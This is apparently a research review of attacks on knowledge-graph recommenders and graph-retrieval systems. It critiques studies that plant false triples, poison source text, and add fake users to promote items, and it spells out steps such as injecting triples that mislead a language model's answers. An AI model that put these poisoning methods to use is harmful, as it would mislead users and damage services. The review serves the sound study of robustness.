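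Zhao and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack is more realistic because an attacker on an online recommender would not know which user-item pairs the system will score. This is plausible for an attacker who wants to degrade the service, but a seller promoting a product already knows the target item and need not know individual users. Zhao and colleagues also warn, without having tested it on a recommender, that adding a wrong category to an item could cause a system to recommend the item to people with no interest in it.

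#### Choosing triples by their scores

In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker cannot access the model's parameters but can query it for the plausibility score of each triple. They sorted the training triples by score, divided them into ten equal bands, and altered triples from one band at a time. Each edit replaced the head, relation or tail with a random alternative.

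The researchers tested eight embedding models on five graphs, altered 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples, and repeated each setting with six random seeds. On FB15k-237, altering 6% of the triples, chosen from the most harmful band, reduced DistMult's MRR by 12.4%, compared with 8.2% when they chose triples at random from the whole graph. The largest drop was 44.5%, for DualE on WN18RR, but random edits alone reduced that model's MRR by 30.9%.

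These comparisons favour the score-based attack. For each setting, Memariani and colleagues report the largest of ten average drops, one for each band, beside a single average for random edits. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the most harmful band would look worse than random edits even if all ten bands were equivalent. The results are also noisy in places. For Keci, another of the models, altering 2% of FB15k-237 from the most harmful band lowered MRR by 12.9%, while altering 4% lowered it by 10.8%.

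The position of the harmful score bands is better evidence that scores matter. In the three denser graphs, the statistically significant drops came mostly from altering triples with middling to high scores. In the two sparse graphs, they shifted towards lower scores. Memariani and colleagues suggest that a dense graph has so many facts about each entity that the model depends little on those it fits poorly, while the best-fitting ones often have other facts to support them. In a sparse graph, a low-scoring triple may be one of the few facts about an entity, so altering it can change that entity's embedding considerably.

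The average entity in each of the sparse graphs appears in about four training triples. The Book-Crossing and Last.FM graphs used to test KGCN have similarly few triples per item. If the pattern carries over, the most harmful edits in such graphs would often concern facts the model fits poorly rather than those it fits best.

A shopper normally sees a ranked list of products, not plausibility scores for triples, so an attacker would probably have to train a separate model on a public copy of the graph to get those scores. Memariani and colleagues also used a separate model to produce them. The edit budgets are also large for a single seller, since 2% of a graph the size of MovieLens-1M's, with 378,151 triples, is about 7,600 edits.

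### Steering answers to chosen questions

Graph reasoning systems answer questions that combine several facts, such as "What treats a disease that causes a sore throat?" Experiments that attack these systems can measure something close to exposure. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents ROAR, an attack that tries to rank a chosen answer near the top for every question with a certain pattern, such as all treatment questions that mention a sore throat.

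The reasoning system gives each question an embedding and ranks entities by their distance from it. To plan the false facts, ROAR minimises

L = (average distance from target questions to the planted answer) + λ (average distance from other questions to their correct answers)

The attack first adjusts the embeddings of the entities in the pattern and their neighbours to make L small. It then searches for triples that would push the embeddings towards these values. It allows a relation between two entities only if the graph already contains that relation between entities of the same categories, so each false triple has a plausible form. This is a grey-box attack because the attacker knows part of the graph and the type of embedding, but not the training questions or the exact architecture. In the medical experiments, the attacker's copy of the graph contained half of the facts.

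Xi and colleagues also tested a second version, which tries to displace correct answers. The table gives the results of both versions when the attacker only adds facts to the graph. Each figure is the share of target questions with the relevant answer in the top five.

| Type of question | Planted answer, before and after promotion | Correct answer, before and after displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 0.05 → 0.55 | 0.98 → 0.72 |
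| Fix for a vulnerability | 0.04 → 0.59 | 0.91 → 0.61 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 → 0.37 | 0.66 → 0.44 |
| Treatment | 0.10 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.68 |
| General facts from Freebase | 0.00 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| Word relations from WordNet | 0.00 → 0.50 | 0.88 → 0.61 |

For questions outside the pattern, the share with a correct answer in the top five fell by at most 0.04. An operator who monitored only overall accuracy could therefore miss the attack. Xi and colleagues report a success rate of 0.97 for treatments, but to reach it the attacker also had to plant misleading evidence in the users' questions.

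They compared ROAR with two attacks adapted from link prediction, which place the planted answer close to the entities in the pattern but do not consider complete questions. The better of these raised the treatment figure to 0.36, while ROAR raised it to 0.86. Link-prediction experiments can therefore understate the risk from an attack designed for a particular task, though they may overstate the risk to a recommender because they don't include interactions.

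ROAR promoted planted treatments more successfully than planted diagnoses, but displaced correct treatments less successfully than correct diagnoses. Xi and colleagues attribute this contrast to the many diagnoses that share a treatment. Each treatment in the medical graph is linked to 16.2 diagnoses on average.

A user in a recommender corresponds to a question in a reasoning system, and an item corresponds to an answer. The parallel is weak for CKE and KGCN, which treat the user's embedding as a free parameter and fit it to clicks. It is stronger for RippleNet, which computes the user's embedding from triples about past items. A false triple whose head is a popular film could enter the ripple sets of everyone who has watched that film, much as a false fact about sore throats can affect every question that mentions them. Even then, training on clicks would adjust the embeddings, a correction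 that the reasoning systems lack.

### Misleading a language model with retrieved triples

Some recommenders, such as the one in *KERAG_R*, put triples from a graph into a language model's prompt. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked four question-answering systems that also retrieve triples for a language model. The attacker knows the question and can add triples to the graph, but does not know the correct answer and has no access to the retriever or the language model.

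The attack has three steps:

1. A language model suggests five wrong but plausible answers that exist as entities in the graph.
2. A second language model, trained on knowledge graphs, proposes chains of relations that could lead from the subject of the question to an answer.
3. The attacker follows each chain to its second-to-last entity and adds a false triple that connects this entity to a wrong answer.

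Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the country where *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed. A single false link between Manchester and England completes a chain that leads to the United Kingdom as the answer.

If the graph has too few entities that fit a chain, the attack adds the missing links at random. It uses at most four triples per wrong answer, or 20 per question. The part of Freebase supplied with each question has about 4,200 triples. The table gives results on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 test questions. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that the system gives.

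| System | F1, no attack | F1, 20 random triples | F1, 20 chosen triples | Planted answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3% | 67.4% | 38.1% | 42.8% |
| GCR | 71.1% | 70.1% | 63.9% | 14.4% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9% | 66.1% | 50.2% | 18.9% |
| G-retriever | 52.4% | 52.2% | 46.3% | 15.0% |

RoG's precision fell from 74.0% to 34.2%, but its recall fell only from 76.1% to 63.9%. The attack mostly added wrong answers alongside the correct ones. That would only partly serve someone who wanted to suppress correct answers, but it would suit a seller, whose product only has to appear in the list.

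The systems retrieved at least one planted triple for more than 90% of questions, so the main weakness was in retrieval. A language model can still ignore a retrieved falsehood if it learned otherwise in its original training. GCR may have resisted the attack better than RoG because it uses a general-purpose language model to choose among the candidates that a specialised model proposes, while RoG relies on the specialised model alone. Zhao and colleagues also found that language models better at reasoning with knowledge graphs were more sensitive to false triples.

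This defence may be weaker in recommendation. A language model may have learned where a well-known film was shot, but its training data won't include a product that came out last week. There is also no single correct answer to what a user will like, so a false attribute can make a product seem suitable without contradicting anything the model has learned.

KERAG_R's retrieval rule limits the attacker, however, because it selects triples about the items in a user's history. A false triple about a new product would not reach people who have never used it, unless the retriever also searched for facts about the candidates, so an attacker would have to falsify facts about items that many people have already used. At 20 triples per question, an attack on 1,000 users with no items in common would require 20,000 false triples.

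Zhao and colleagues call their attack poisoning, but they add false triples to the graphs that accompany the test questions. The language models receive these triples as input and are not retrained on them, so this is evasion in the sense used here, and removing the triples would end the attack.

### Poisoning the text behind a graph

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) tests an attack on the text that two question-answering systems, GraphRAG and LightRAG, use to build their graphs. After the attack, accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG.

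The attack changed the size of the graphs much less than their content. One graph went from 379 edges to 390, a change that would hardly show up in a check on the number of triples. The study compares the graphs before and after the attack by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The lowest value was 0.0789, on LightRAG. For two graphs of equal size, this means only about 15% of the edges in each also appear in the other.

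Part of such a difference could come from the extraction itself, because a language model may name the same entity differently on each run. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of harm than the low similarity. To promote a product this way, a seller would have to get the program to extract particular false facts, which is harder than making its answers wrong.

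## Experiments that corrupt or remove the whole graph

Researchers in two studies damaged entire knowledge graphs, without targeting any particular item, and measured how much accuracy the recommenders lost. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered the graphs behind models that had already been trained, which is evasion on a very large scale. Zhang and colleagues retrained their models on each altered graph, so their experiments are closer to poisoning. In both studies, the recommenders often lost little accuracy, which might seem to suggest that they hardly depend on the graph and that poisoning it would do little harm.

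### Trained models on an altered graph

Raman and colleagues wanted to know whether models use a knowledge graph as a person would, by following meaningful facts. They trained KGCN and RippleNet on MovieLens-20M and Last.FM, froze the parameters, and then altered the whole graph in one of five ways:

- Relation swapping exchanges the relations of two random triples.
- Relation replacement gives a triple the relation that a separate link-prediction model finds least plausible.
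- Learned replacement also inserts implausible relations, but uses reinforcement learning to pick those that keep AUC high.
- Edge rewiring replaces the tail of a triple with an entity that is not a neighbour of the head.
- Edge deletion removes all but ten triples.

In another test, they gave every entity random neighbours. To imitate a cold start, they used only 40% of the training data for MovieLens-20M and 20% for Last.FM. The table gives AUC in percent, averaged over three runs. A random ordering would score 50.

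| Graph | KGCN, MovieLens-20M | RippleNet, MovieLens-20M | KGCN, Last.FM | RippleNet, Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.62 | 97.46 | 55.99 | 56.23 |
| Relations swapped | 96.62 | 97.46 | 55.98 | 56.23 |
| Relations replaced | 96.50 | 97.45 | 55.98 | 56.22 |
| Relations replaced by learning | 96.53 | 97.25 | 56.04 | 56.28 |
| Edges rewired | 96.24 | 93.42 | 55.98 | 53.74 |
| Random neighbours | 96.21 | 92.11 | 55.91 | 51.04 |
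| All but ten triples deleted | 90.36 | 90.22 | 50.96 | 45.98 |
| No graph | 91.30 | 91.30 | 50.75 | 50.75 |

Changing relations made almost no difference. Rewiring hardly affected KGCN, but on MovieLens-20M it reduced RippleNet's 6.16-point lead over the recommender without a graph by 4.04 points. Deletion hurt performance the most in every case.

The Last.FM figures are weak evidence because every model performed close to chance. KGCN had reached an AUC of 0.794 on Last.FM in its designers' own tests, which used the full training data. Both models have the same figure in the "no graph" row, so it comes from a single recommender, which Raman and colleagues do not identify. Part of the gap between that row and the others may therefore come from the architecture rather than the facts in the graph.

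Learned replacement searches for a graph that seems senseless but keeps accuracy high, and it found one. This result doesn't show how much harm the worst changes could do, because an attacker would instead look for a graph that seems sensible but changes the recommendations.

### Why connections mattered more than relation labels

In KGCN, a relation affects only the weight of a neighbour. After relations are swapped, the model still averages the same neighbours' embeddings, with slightly different weights. These weights contributed little even before the swap, since KGCN did almost as well on MovieLens-20M with all neighbours weighted equally. RippleNet also uses relations only to weight triples. The result might not hold for KGIN, where a wrong relation label also changes the vector that a neighbour contributes.

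Rewiring changes the neighbours in both models, yet KGCN lost far less performance than RippleNet. Raman and colleagues suggest that RippleNet is more sensitive because it follows edges in one direction only. Another possible reason is that RippleNet's formula builds the user's entire embedding from the tails of triples, so rewiring replaces nearly all of it. KGCN keeps a trained embedding for the user and another for the item, so rewiring changes only the neighbours' contribution.

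It is less obvious why KGCN did so much better with random neighbours than with almost none. In the simplified one-layer version, a film's score is u · v + u · m, where m is the average of its neighbours' embeddings. If all films have random neighbours, each film's m is roughly the average embedding of all entities, so u · m adds about the same amount to every score and the order depends on u · v. Deleting the neighbours makes m zero, which leaves the same order. The simplified version therefore predicts similar results for the two changes, but the AUC was 96.21 with random neighbours and 90.36 with almost none. The difference must come from something the simplified version leaves out. It may be the nonlinear function, which training had adjusted to inputs that include neighbours, or the way the program handles items that have none.

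This also helps explain why three of the four deletion results are below those of the recommender without a graph. A frozen model was not trained to work without neighbours, so deletion measures the disruption caused by removing them as well as the value of the facts.

In another task, commonsense question answering, the same relation-swapping procedure did cut a model's accuracy on one set of questions, from 56.87% to 53.42%, practically the same as without a graph. On a second set, it did not reduce accuracy. A model's tolerance of wrong labels thus depends on the task and the data as well as the architecture.

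### Retraining on an altered graph

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on MovieLens-1M, Amazon-Books, Book-Crossing and Last.FM. The models included CKE, RippleNet, KGCN, KGAT and KGIN. They also included CFKG, which merges interactions and facts into one graph, and KGRec, which uses attention to give more weight to the facts that seem most useful. The researchers ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

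To compare the effects, they defined a score called KGER, for "KG utilization efficiency in recommendation":

KGER = (M(G) − M(G − Δ)) / (Δ × M(G))

M(G) is the accuracy with the original graph, measured by MRR unless stated otherwise. M(G − Δ) is the accuracy after a share Δ of the graph has been distorted (made false) or removed. A positive KGER means accuracy fell. For CFKG on Amazon-Books, KGER was 0.156 with half the triples distorted. Multiplying by Δ gives 0.156 × 0.5 = 0.078, so MRR fell by 7.8%.

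Dividing by Δ magnifies chance differences when Δ is small. If MRR varies by 1% between runs, KGER varies by 0.01 when the whole graph is altered but by 0.04 when a quarter of it is. This section therefore converts the results to percentage changes in MRR.

#### Removing the graph

Zhang and colleagues removed the knowledge graph's facts in two ways. In one, they replaced the graph with triples that duplicate the training interactions. In the other, they connected each item only to itself.

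With restated interactions, MRR fell in 21 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset and rose in 19. With self-connections, it fell in 28, rose in 10 and stayed the same in two, and the median change was a fall of about 1%.

The largest gains came from restating the interactions. On Last.FM, restating them raised CFKG's MRR by 41.6%, from 0.558 to 0.790, while self-connections lowered it to 0.538. KGAT's MRR rose from 0.566 to 0.688 with restated interactions but only to 0.574 with self-connections. The improvement must therefore have come mostly from the added interaction triples, not from removing the facts, so the self-connected graph is the fairer test of what the facts contribute.

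Some models depended heavily on having a graph. On MovieLens-1M, KGRec's MRR fell 46%, from 0.672 to 0.363, when self-connections replaced the graph. KGIN's MRR fell 13% on MovieLens-1M and 14% on Book-Crossing.

#### False and missing facts

Zhang and colleagues distorted triples by replacing their heads, relations and tails with random ones. Only KGIN became consistently less accurate as the share of distorted triples rose. Its MRR on Book-Crossing fell by 4.5% with a quarter of the triples distorted, 6.8% with half, 9.5% with three quarters and 10.2% with all of them. The MRR of the other nine models stayed between 87.01% and 101.62% of its original value.

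When triples were deleted in a separate experiment, KGRec was the only model whose accuracy fell consistently on all four datasets. The table compares the results when every triple is false with those when every triple is deleted. Each cell gives the percentage fall in MRR, first for false and then for deleted triples. A negative number means MRR rose.

| Model | MovieLens-1M | Amazon-Books | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
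|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFKG | 0.2 / 0.0 | 13.0 / 4.2 | −0.5 / −0.5 | 6.8 / 2.3 |
| CKE | 0.2 / 0.4 | 1.1 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| KGCN | 0.1 / −0.6 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 5.7 | 4.5 / 3.5 |
| RippleNet | 1.6 / 6.3 | 7.7 / 3.4 | 5.6 / −0.5 | 1.0 / −2.6 |
| KGAT | 0.9 / −0.1 | 4.8 / −0.1 | 5.4 / 3.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 |
| KGIN | 3.3 / 12.9 | 5.4 / 1.7 | 10.2 / 8.8 | 7.0 / −6.0 |
| KGRec | 4.4 / 46.2 | 3.9 / 8.5 | 6.8 / 24.2 | 11.4 / 19.4 |
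| Mean of all ten models | 1.1 / 6.3 | 3.7 / 2.1 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 4.1 / 1.4 |

False triples did the least harm on MovieLens-1M, which has by far the most interactions per user. This fits the expectation that models rely more on the graph when interactions are sparse.

For KGAT, false facts were worse than none on all four datasets, so they did some harm beyond the loss of true facts. KGRec, by contrast, did better with false facts than with none. On MovieLens-1M it lost 4.4% with an entirely false graph and 46.2% with no facts. Similarly, the frozen KGCN did better with random neighbours than with almost none. Such models need facts to aggregate, and true ones are only slightly better for this than false ones. Retraining probably helps, because a random graph stays the same throughout training and the embeddings can adapt to it.

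Deleting entities generally did more damage than deleting triples when the deleted share was below half. Zhang and colleagues point out that deleting an entity also deletes every triple that contains it. A triple remains only if both its entities do, so deleting a random quarter of the entities removes about 1 − 0.75² = 44% of the triples.

They also removed the five most common relations in each graph, one at a time, and retrained four models. MRR rose in 47.5% of cases. This is weak evidence that many kinds of fact are useless, because ten of these 20 relations form pairs that state the same facts in opposite directions. In the MovieLens-1M graph, for example, one relation leads from actors to films in 92,267 triples and another leads from films to actors in 92,254. Removing either leaves nearly all the facts about actors in place.

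#### Cold-start users

For the cold-start tests, Zhang and colleagues randomly selected 10% of the users who had interacted with more than 25 items. They kept one, three or five of each selected user's interactions for training and hid the rest.

The effects were larger but very unstable. With three interactions per user and half the triples distorted or deleted, KGER ranged from −1.890 to 1.012, equivalent to a 94.5% rise in MRR and a 50.6% fall. Both extremes are from Last.FM, where RippleNet's results show that a single figure means little. RippleNet's MRR fell by 22.6% with a quarter of the triples deleted, rose by 94.5% with half deleted, and fell by 34.9% with three quarters deleted.

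The sample was probably too small. Last.FM has 21,173 interactions, so at most 814 users can have more than 25, and a tenth of that is 81 users. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the larger absolute values of KGER that graphs have more influence on cold-start users. But a chance rise and a real fall of the same size give the same absolute value, so noise alone could produce this result.

The effect was clearer on Amazon-Books, where making every triple false reduced all ten models' accuracy for cold-start users, whether they had one, three or five training interactions. The average fall was between 10% and 13%, compared with 3.7% in the main experiment. CFKG lost 25% with three interactions per user. True facts therefore help users with little recorded history, at least on this dataset.

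These tests concern new users. Someone who wants to promote a product is more interested in new items, which neither study tested separately.

### Sampled rankings and untuned models

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, each hidden item competed with only 50 random ones. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, show that this kind of sampling can reverse which recommender scores higher. In their example with 10,000 items, recommender A places five hidden items at rank 100 each. Recommender C places one at rank 2 and the others between ranks 212 and 5,342. Over the full catalogue, the mean reciprocal rank is 0.010 for A and 0.101 for C. When each hidden item competes with only 99 random ones, A scores 0.630 and C 0.325. A ranks 99 items above each hidden item, but on average the sample includes only about one of them, so the hidden item usually appears to be first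 or second.

The effect on the graph experiments follows from a formula in Rendle (2019), *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*. For a user with one hidden item at rank r among n items, the expected reciprocal rank against m random items is

(1 − (1 − p)^(m+1)) / (p(m + 1)), where p = (r − 1)/(n − 1)

MovieLens-1M has 3,498 items, and m is 50.

| True rank | Reciprocal rank in the full catalogue | Expected value against 50 random items |
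|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.938 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.718 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.533 |

If a false graph pushed a hidden film from rank 10 to rank 50, the film would drop out of the top ten. Its reciprocal rank would fall by 80% in the full catalogue but by only 23% in the sampled test. An MRR that stays between 87% and 102% of its original value can therefore hide larger changes near the top of the list. Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling where possible and propose corrections where it is unavoidable, but *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) warns that even the best estimates may be inaccurate near the top of the list.

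Zhang and colleagues also tuned each model's settings, such as its learning rate, only on the original graph. This puts the altered graphs at a disadvantage, so it would tend to exaggerate the harm from altering them. When they retuned four models on Book-Crossing and Last.FM as a check, the results changed by 1.5% on average. That change is small, but many of the effects they measured are small too. The check also left out KGIN and KGRec, which had some of the largest losses.

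Repeated runs differ by a similar amount. KGAT's MRR on the original Book-Crossing graph is 0.349 in the main experiment and 0.337 in the one that removes single relations, a difference of 3.4% on the same graph. A change of one or two per cent in a single case is therefore weak evidence of an effect, although changes in the same direction across many cases, as on Amazon-Books, are more convincing.

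Tuning also affects how to interpret KGIN's losses. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) ran KGIN's published code and compared it with carefully tuned interaction-only methods. On Amazon-Book, KGIN had a recall at 20 of 0.143, where its designers had reported 0.1687. A simple method that recommends items whose audiences resemble those of items in the user's history reached 0.164. It also beat KGIN on the Alibaba fashion data, by 0.122 to 0.102. Shehzad and colleagues also found that test data had leaked into the training data for 17,290 of 23,566 users in KGIN's version of a Last-FM dataset, which is different from the one Zhang and colleagues used.

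KGIN becomes less accurate when its graph is distorted, which shows that it depends on the graph but not that the graph makes it more accurate than a recommender without one. An operator could therefore take on the risk of graph poisoning without getting better recommendations.

### Accuracy and the exposure of one item

Neither study claims to show that these recommenders are safe from attack. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their random distortion from carefully crafted false knowledge. Stable accuracy also doesn't imply safety, because an attack that promotes one item barely changes average accuracy.

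Suppose a service shows every user ten items and has a precision of 0.20, meaning that two of the ten are hidden items the user actually chose. An attacker gets a target item that nobody wants into every list. If the item it displaces is no more or less likely than the others to be a good recommendation, each user loses 0.2 good recommendations on average, and precision becomes

(2 − 0.2)/10 = 0.18

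The target's hit ratio, the share of users who are shown it, goes from 0 to 1. Precision may fall even less if the target displaces the tenth item, which is usually one of the weaker recommendations.

A smaller attack would be even harder to notice. If the target enters the lists of only one user in ten, precision falls to 0.198. In a catalogue the size of MovieLens-1M's, an item listed at random would reach 10/3,498 = 0.3% of users, so this attack still gives the target about 35 times that exposure.

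The metrics in the two studies are even less sensitive to one intruding target item. For one hidden item ranked r among n items, AUC is (n − r)/(n − 1). If the target moves from below the hidden item to above it, r increases by one and AUC falls by 1/(n − 1). With 10,000 items, a target at the top of every list would lower AUC by at most 0.01 percentage points, the smallest difference that Raman and colleagues' figures can show.

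In the sampled test on MovieLens-1M, the target is among the 50 random items only 1.4% of the time. If the target pushes a hidden film from first place to second, the film's reciprocal rank falls by 50% in the full catalogue, but by an expected 0.7% in the sampled test. A 0.7% drop is well within the variation between Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

AUC can also make substantial changes look small. By the same formula, in a catalogue of 10,000 items, KGCN's loss of 0.38 points after rewiring would lower a hidden item by 38 places on average, and RippleNet's loss of 4.04 points would lower it by about 400. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, recommends top-weighted metrics over AUC for this kind of task, because users are likely to look only at the highest-ranked items.

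The changes also differ in scale. Zhang and colleagues altered at least a quarter of the graph, which on MovieLens-1M is about 94,500 triples. The graph has on average 108 triples per film, so an attacker who falsified everything about one typical film would alter about 0.03% of the graph. This would hardly affect average accuracy, even if it completely changed which users were recommended the film.

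### Models that barely use their graphs

If a model's scores do not depend on its graph, no false triple can promote an item, even one an attacker has chosen carefully. CKE comes closest to this. When Zhang and colleagues falsified or deleted the entire graph, its MRR changed by no more than 1.4% on any dataset. The one-number version of CKE predicts this result for items with plenty of interactions.

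The frozen KGCN provides more direct evidence, because its embeddings could not adapt to the altered graph. Rewiring every edge lowered its AUC by less than half a point. AUC would have fallen far more if neighbours made up a large part of each film's score, and a different part for each film, because rewiring would then have scrambled the ranking. An attacker who changes the neighbours of a typical film on MovieLens-20M therefore probably has limited influence on KGCN. RippleNet's much larger loss on the same data suggests that the attacker would have more influence on that model.

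However, stable accuracy after retraining may only mean that the facts add little to what the model can learn from interactions, not that the model makes no use of its graph. On MovieLens-1M, for example, KGRec's accuracy hardly depended on whether the facts were true, but its MRR fell by almost half when they were removed. Some of that loss may be due to settings chosen for the full graph, but a model that relies this much on its connections could well be affected by a false one.

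The argument is also weakest for new items, which are the ones most worth attacking. CKE is insensitive to an item's triples when interactions outweigh them, but a new item has no interactions. An average over all hidden items mostly reflects items that many people have chosen, so corrupting or removing the graph might have little effect on the average even if the model relies heavily on the graph for new items.

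Comparing the recommended lists would show more than comparing accuracy. An experimenter could copy some of a popular item's triples to a new item, retrain the model, and count how many users are now shown the new item. Neither Raman and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured this or counted how many lists changed when they altered the graph.

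## Experiments with fake users

Every kind of recommender learns from interactions, so an experimenter could add the same fake users to a knowledge-graph recommender, an interaction-graph model and matrix factorisation, then compare how many genuine users see the target item. Published experiments make only part of this comparison, but they do measure the target's exposure, unlike experiments that corrupt or remove a whole graph. In some of them, the attacker also uses a knowledge graph, but only to choose what the fake users click.

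### How KGAttack chooses items

A fake user who clicked only on the target item would not connect that item to anyone's tastes, so fake profiles also contain other items. On MovieLens-1M, an attacker can choose 15 films to go with the target in about 10⁴¹ ways.

KGAttack, from *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*, uses facts about items to narrow down which ones its fake users click on. To promote the fifth *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, the fake users might click on both that film and the first, which the graph connects through facts such as shared actors and genre. Real fans of the first film then resemble the fake users, so the recommender becomes more likely to show them the fifth.

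The attack builds the profiles step by step:

1. Each profile starts with the target item.
2. The attack picks one item already in the profile as an anchor.
3. It follows triples from the anchor for up to two hops and collects a pool of the items it reaches, 200 on MovieLens-1M and 50 on Book-Crossing and Last.FM.
4. It adds one item from the pool to the profile, then returns to step 2 until the profile is long enough. Against most recommenders, this means 16 films or books, or four musicians.
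5. After every three fake users, it checks the recommendations of 50 "spy" accounts. The share of them that now see the target is the reward.

Two neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning, choose the anchor and the new item. They represent each item by combining its TransE embedding with those of neighbouring entities. Always using the target as the anchor would be simpler, but the attack could get stuck if the target has few informative triples.

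This black-box attack has a budget of 75 fake users, or 25 rounds of feedback. Not counting the spy accounts, the fake users equal 1.3% of the users on MovieLens-1M, 0.6% on Book-Crossing and 4.0% on Last.FM. An earlier attack, PoisonRec, also learns from such feedback but chooses items without using facts about them.

### Results against PinSage

The main test used PinSage, an interaction-graph model that can compute representations for new users without retraining. The experimenters froze its parameters and added the fake users to its input graph, so this was an evasion attack. They promoted ten target items, each with fewer than ten interactions. The table gives the target item's hit ratio at 20.

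| Attack | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Target and random items | 0.464 | 0.706 | 0.242 |
| Target and random items near it in the graph | 0.398 | 0.862 | 0.282 |
| PoisonRec | 0.610 | 0.930 | 0.442 |
| PoisonRec with the graph | 0.628 | 0.930 | 0.438 |
| KGAttack | 0.672 | 0.934 | 0.452 |

On MovieLens-1M and Book-Crossing, most of the effect came from the fake users' clicks on the target item. A target has at most nine genuine interactions, so 75 fake users make up at least 89% of its neighbours in the interaction graph. Fake users who clicked only on random items left the hit ratio on MovieLens-1M at 0.000.

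Facts about items added much less to the attacks' success. Giving PoisonRec the graph raised its hit ratio on MovieLens-1M from 0.610 to 0.628 but did not help on the other two datasets. KGAttack did better than PoisonRec on all three, but by only 0.004 on Book-Crossing and 0.010 on Last.FM. When the experimenters let KGAttack choose items from the whole catalogue on MovieLens-1M, its hit ratio fell from 0.672 to 0.628.

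KGAttack's lead over PoisonRec may be partly due to chance. On MovieLens-1M, KGAttack's hit ratio was 0.672 when it searched two hops from the anchor, 0.514 with three hops and 0.608 with four. These gaps are at least as large as its lead over PoisonRec, and there is no obvious reason why three hops should be worse than both two and four.

The hit ratios also overstate how often a real user would see the target. The experimenters ranked it among about 100 random items rather than the full catalogue, so a random ranking would put it in the top 20 about a fifth of the time. Without an attack, the hit ratios on Book-Crossing and Last.FM were almost exactly that. On MovieLens-1M, a target that ranked 700th of the 3,532 films for a user would count as a hit about half the time, even though it would be far too low to appear in a top 20 drawn from the full catalogue.

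### Does reading a knowledge graph add exposure?

In the same study, the experimenters attacked KGCN, which uses a knowledge graph, and NeuMF, which uses only interactions and adds a neural network to matrix factorisation. This time they retrained the recommenders on the poisoned interactions. They report that using the graph to choose items made attacks on KGCN significantly more effective, and attribute this to KGCN's use of connections between items.

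This may be because each click in KGCN also pulls the director's embedding towards the user's. Suppose the director has a weight of 1/4 in every film and the fake user's embedding is f. If the target is the only film by its director in the profile, the total pull on the director is f/4. If the profile has eight films by this director, the total is 2f. This affects the target because the director's embedding is part of the target's representation. In matrix factorisation, clicks on other films affect the target only indirectly, for instance by changing f.

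The same pull also raises the scores of the director's other films, though, so the target need not overtake them. And the results suggest an extra exposure in KGCN without proving it:

- The victims differ in more than their use of a knowledge graph. PinSage was frozen while KGCN was retrained, and KGCN and NeuMF have different architectures.
- The results for KGCN and NeuMF appear only in a chart, which omits the hit ratios without an attack.
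- A larger gain from choosing items with the graph does not mean greater vulnerability overall. An attack could benefit more from the graph on KGCN than on NeuMF and still reach fewer KGCN users.

A better test would compare KGCN with a copy whose graph connects each item only to itself, as Zhang and colleagues did when measuring accuracy. If the same fake users promoted the target item more in the original KGCN, the difference would come from the knowledge graph.

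### Choosing items by semantic relatedness

Public facts can also help an attacker against recommenders that use no knowledge graph. SAShA, a semantics-aware attack from 2020, fills fake profiles with items whose facts resemble the target's. It measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which counts the facts two items share and adjusts for how many each has, so a shared genre counts as much as a shared director.

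Merra, Anelli and colleagues, in *Empowering shilling attacks with Katz and Exclusivity-based relatedness*, tried two alternatives in 2024. Katz relatedness depends on the number of short paths between two items in the graph. Exclusivity gives more weight to rare connections. For a relation from i to j,

exclusivity = 1/(a + b − 1)

where a is the number of relations of that type that leave i, and b is the number that enter j. The weight of a path is 1 divided by the sum of 1/exclusivity over its links.

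Suppose two films have the same sole director, who made nine films. Each film's link to the director has an exclusivity of 1/9, so the path between the films has a weight of 1/18. If the two films also share a genre that contains 500 films, and each belongs to three genres, the path through the genre has a weight of 1/1,004. The shared director then counts about 56 times as much as the shared genre.

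For each target item, the attack fills the rest of each fake profile with items drawn at random from the quarter of the catalogue most related to the target. Merra and colleagues took their facts from DBpedia, a public graph based on Wikipedia, and promoted 50 random items in each of two datasets. They attacked matrix factorisation, NeuMF and two neighbourhood methods, User-kNN and Item-kNN. User-kNN recommends what the 40 most similar users liked, while Item-kNN recommends items with ratings similar to those of items the user liked. The table shows the percentage of users who had the target in their top ten when 1% of accounts were fake and the attack used facts about the items' categories.

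| Dataset and victim | Random items | Cosine (SAShA) | Katz | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibraryThing, User-kNN | 7.4 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| LibraryThing, Item-kNN | 28.9 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 29.2 |
| LibraryThing, matrix factorisation | 76.6 | 78.4 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| LibraryThing, NeuMF | 6.1 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Yahoo!Movies, User-kNN | 19.3 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 19.7 |
| Yahoo!Movies, Item-kNN | 32.6 | 31.6 | 34.3 | 33.9 |
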